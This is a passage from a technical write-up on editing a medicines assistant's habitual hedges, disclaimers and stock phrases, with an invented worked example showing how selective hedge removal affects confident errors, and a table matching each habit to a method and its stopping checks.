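This is the only method of the four that directly targets needless hedges, and it can't make the assistant invent a dose as long as the editor changes only the wording. With the rewriting prompt from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, the editor could also swap a hedge for a firmer or weaker one, guided by a profile of how confident each hedge sounds. The profile is a range of values, which makes sense because readers disagree about what "probably" means.

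In an invented example, the assistant gives 1,000 answers. It states 600 plainly, and 570 of those are right. It hedges the other 400, and 310 of those are right. The samples agree on 250 of the hedged answers, of which 240 are right, and disagree on the other 150, of which 70 are right.

| | Original answers | Hedges removed where samples agree | All hedges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 400 | 150 | 0 |
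| Confident errors | 30 | 40 | 120 |
| Error rate among plain answers | 5.0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| AUROC of a hedge | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

Selective editing removes more than half of the hedges, and unhedged answers remain as reliable as before. The remaining hedges are also more informative. Selective editing adds 10 confident errors, while removing every hedge would add 90.

The numbers depend on how often the assistant is consistently wrong. If only 200 of the 250 agreed answers were right, editing would add 50 confident errors and almost double the error rate among plain answers, to 9.4%. The developer therefore has to grade a sample of hedged answers before removing any hedges. A sensible rule is to remove hedges only when agreement is high enough that the answers are right at least as often as the assistant's existing plain answers.

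In the puzzle-game study by Poelitz and colleagues, readers' acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49% when those moves carried hedges based on the model's own uncertainty. Removing such hedges should help readers a good deal. But readers also accepted wrong moves that had no hedge slightly more often than before (62% against 56%). This rise may be chance, or readers who see hedges on some answers may take the lack of a hedge on others as a sign of confidence.

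Editing works through any interface that allows repeated questions, but the extra samples add to running costs. If the assistant hedges 40% of its answers and each of those needs ten more samples, it generates an average of five answers per question, plus the edits. Customers also have to wait, because the software can't show an answer until it has checked it. The developer can store and reuse the results for common questions.

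No experiment yet shows that calibration survives this kind of editing. The argument that it does relies on arithmetic and on the finding that agreement between samples often separates right answers from wrong ones. For the medicines assistant, a reasonable approach is to try a prompt first, then editing, and to fine-tune only if sampling takes too much compute.

### Matching the method to the habit

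Hedges need this much care because they can carry information. Em dashes and overused names usually don't, so a penalty is often good enough for them. For long lists of stock phrases, an alternative is to train the model to avoid them, since one such method, FTPO, kept Gemma's stories at about their original quality.

A habitual disclaimer, such as "Consult a pharmacist" at the end of every answer, is needed in some answers but doesn't help readers identify which ones. A prompt can specify when to include the advice, while a penalty would remove it from every answer.

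The last column of the table shows the support for the choice of method. The checks and stopping results are based on reasoning alone, except for the stopping result for chains of thought, which also draws on the experiment with edited chains.

| Habit | Method | First check | Result that should stop the deployment | Basis for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, such as em dashes | Hard ban on every token containing the mark | Whether the list also blocks marks the text needs, as in dose ranges | Any changed number or range, or garbled words | Reasoning |
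| Stock phrase | Backtracking, or trained suppression for a long list | Whether the phrase comes from the prompt | Readers who don't know which is which prefer the old answers | Experiments on stories |
| Habitual disclaimer | Prompt that says when to include it | Whether it is equally common in right and wrong answers | A warning disappears from an answer that needs it | Reasoning |
| Hedge that carries information | Editing after measuring confidence | Whether hedged answers with agreeing samples are as accurate as plain ones | The error rate among plain answers rises | Reasoning, with experiments only on adding hedges |
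| Words in a chain of thought | No penalty, or a soft one if the reasoning runs on too long | Whether a penalty meant for the answer also reaches the reasoning | Calibration gets worse, even if accuracy holds | Experiments on accuracy and length |
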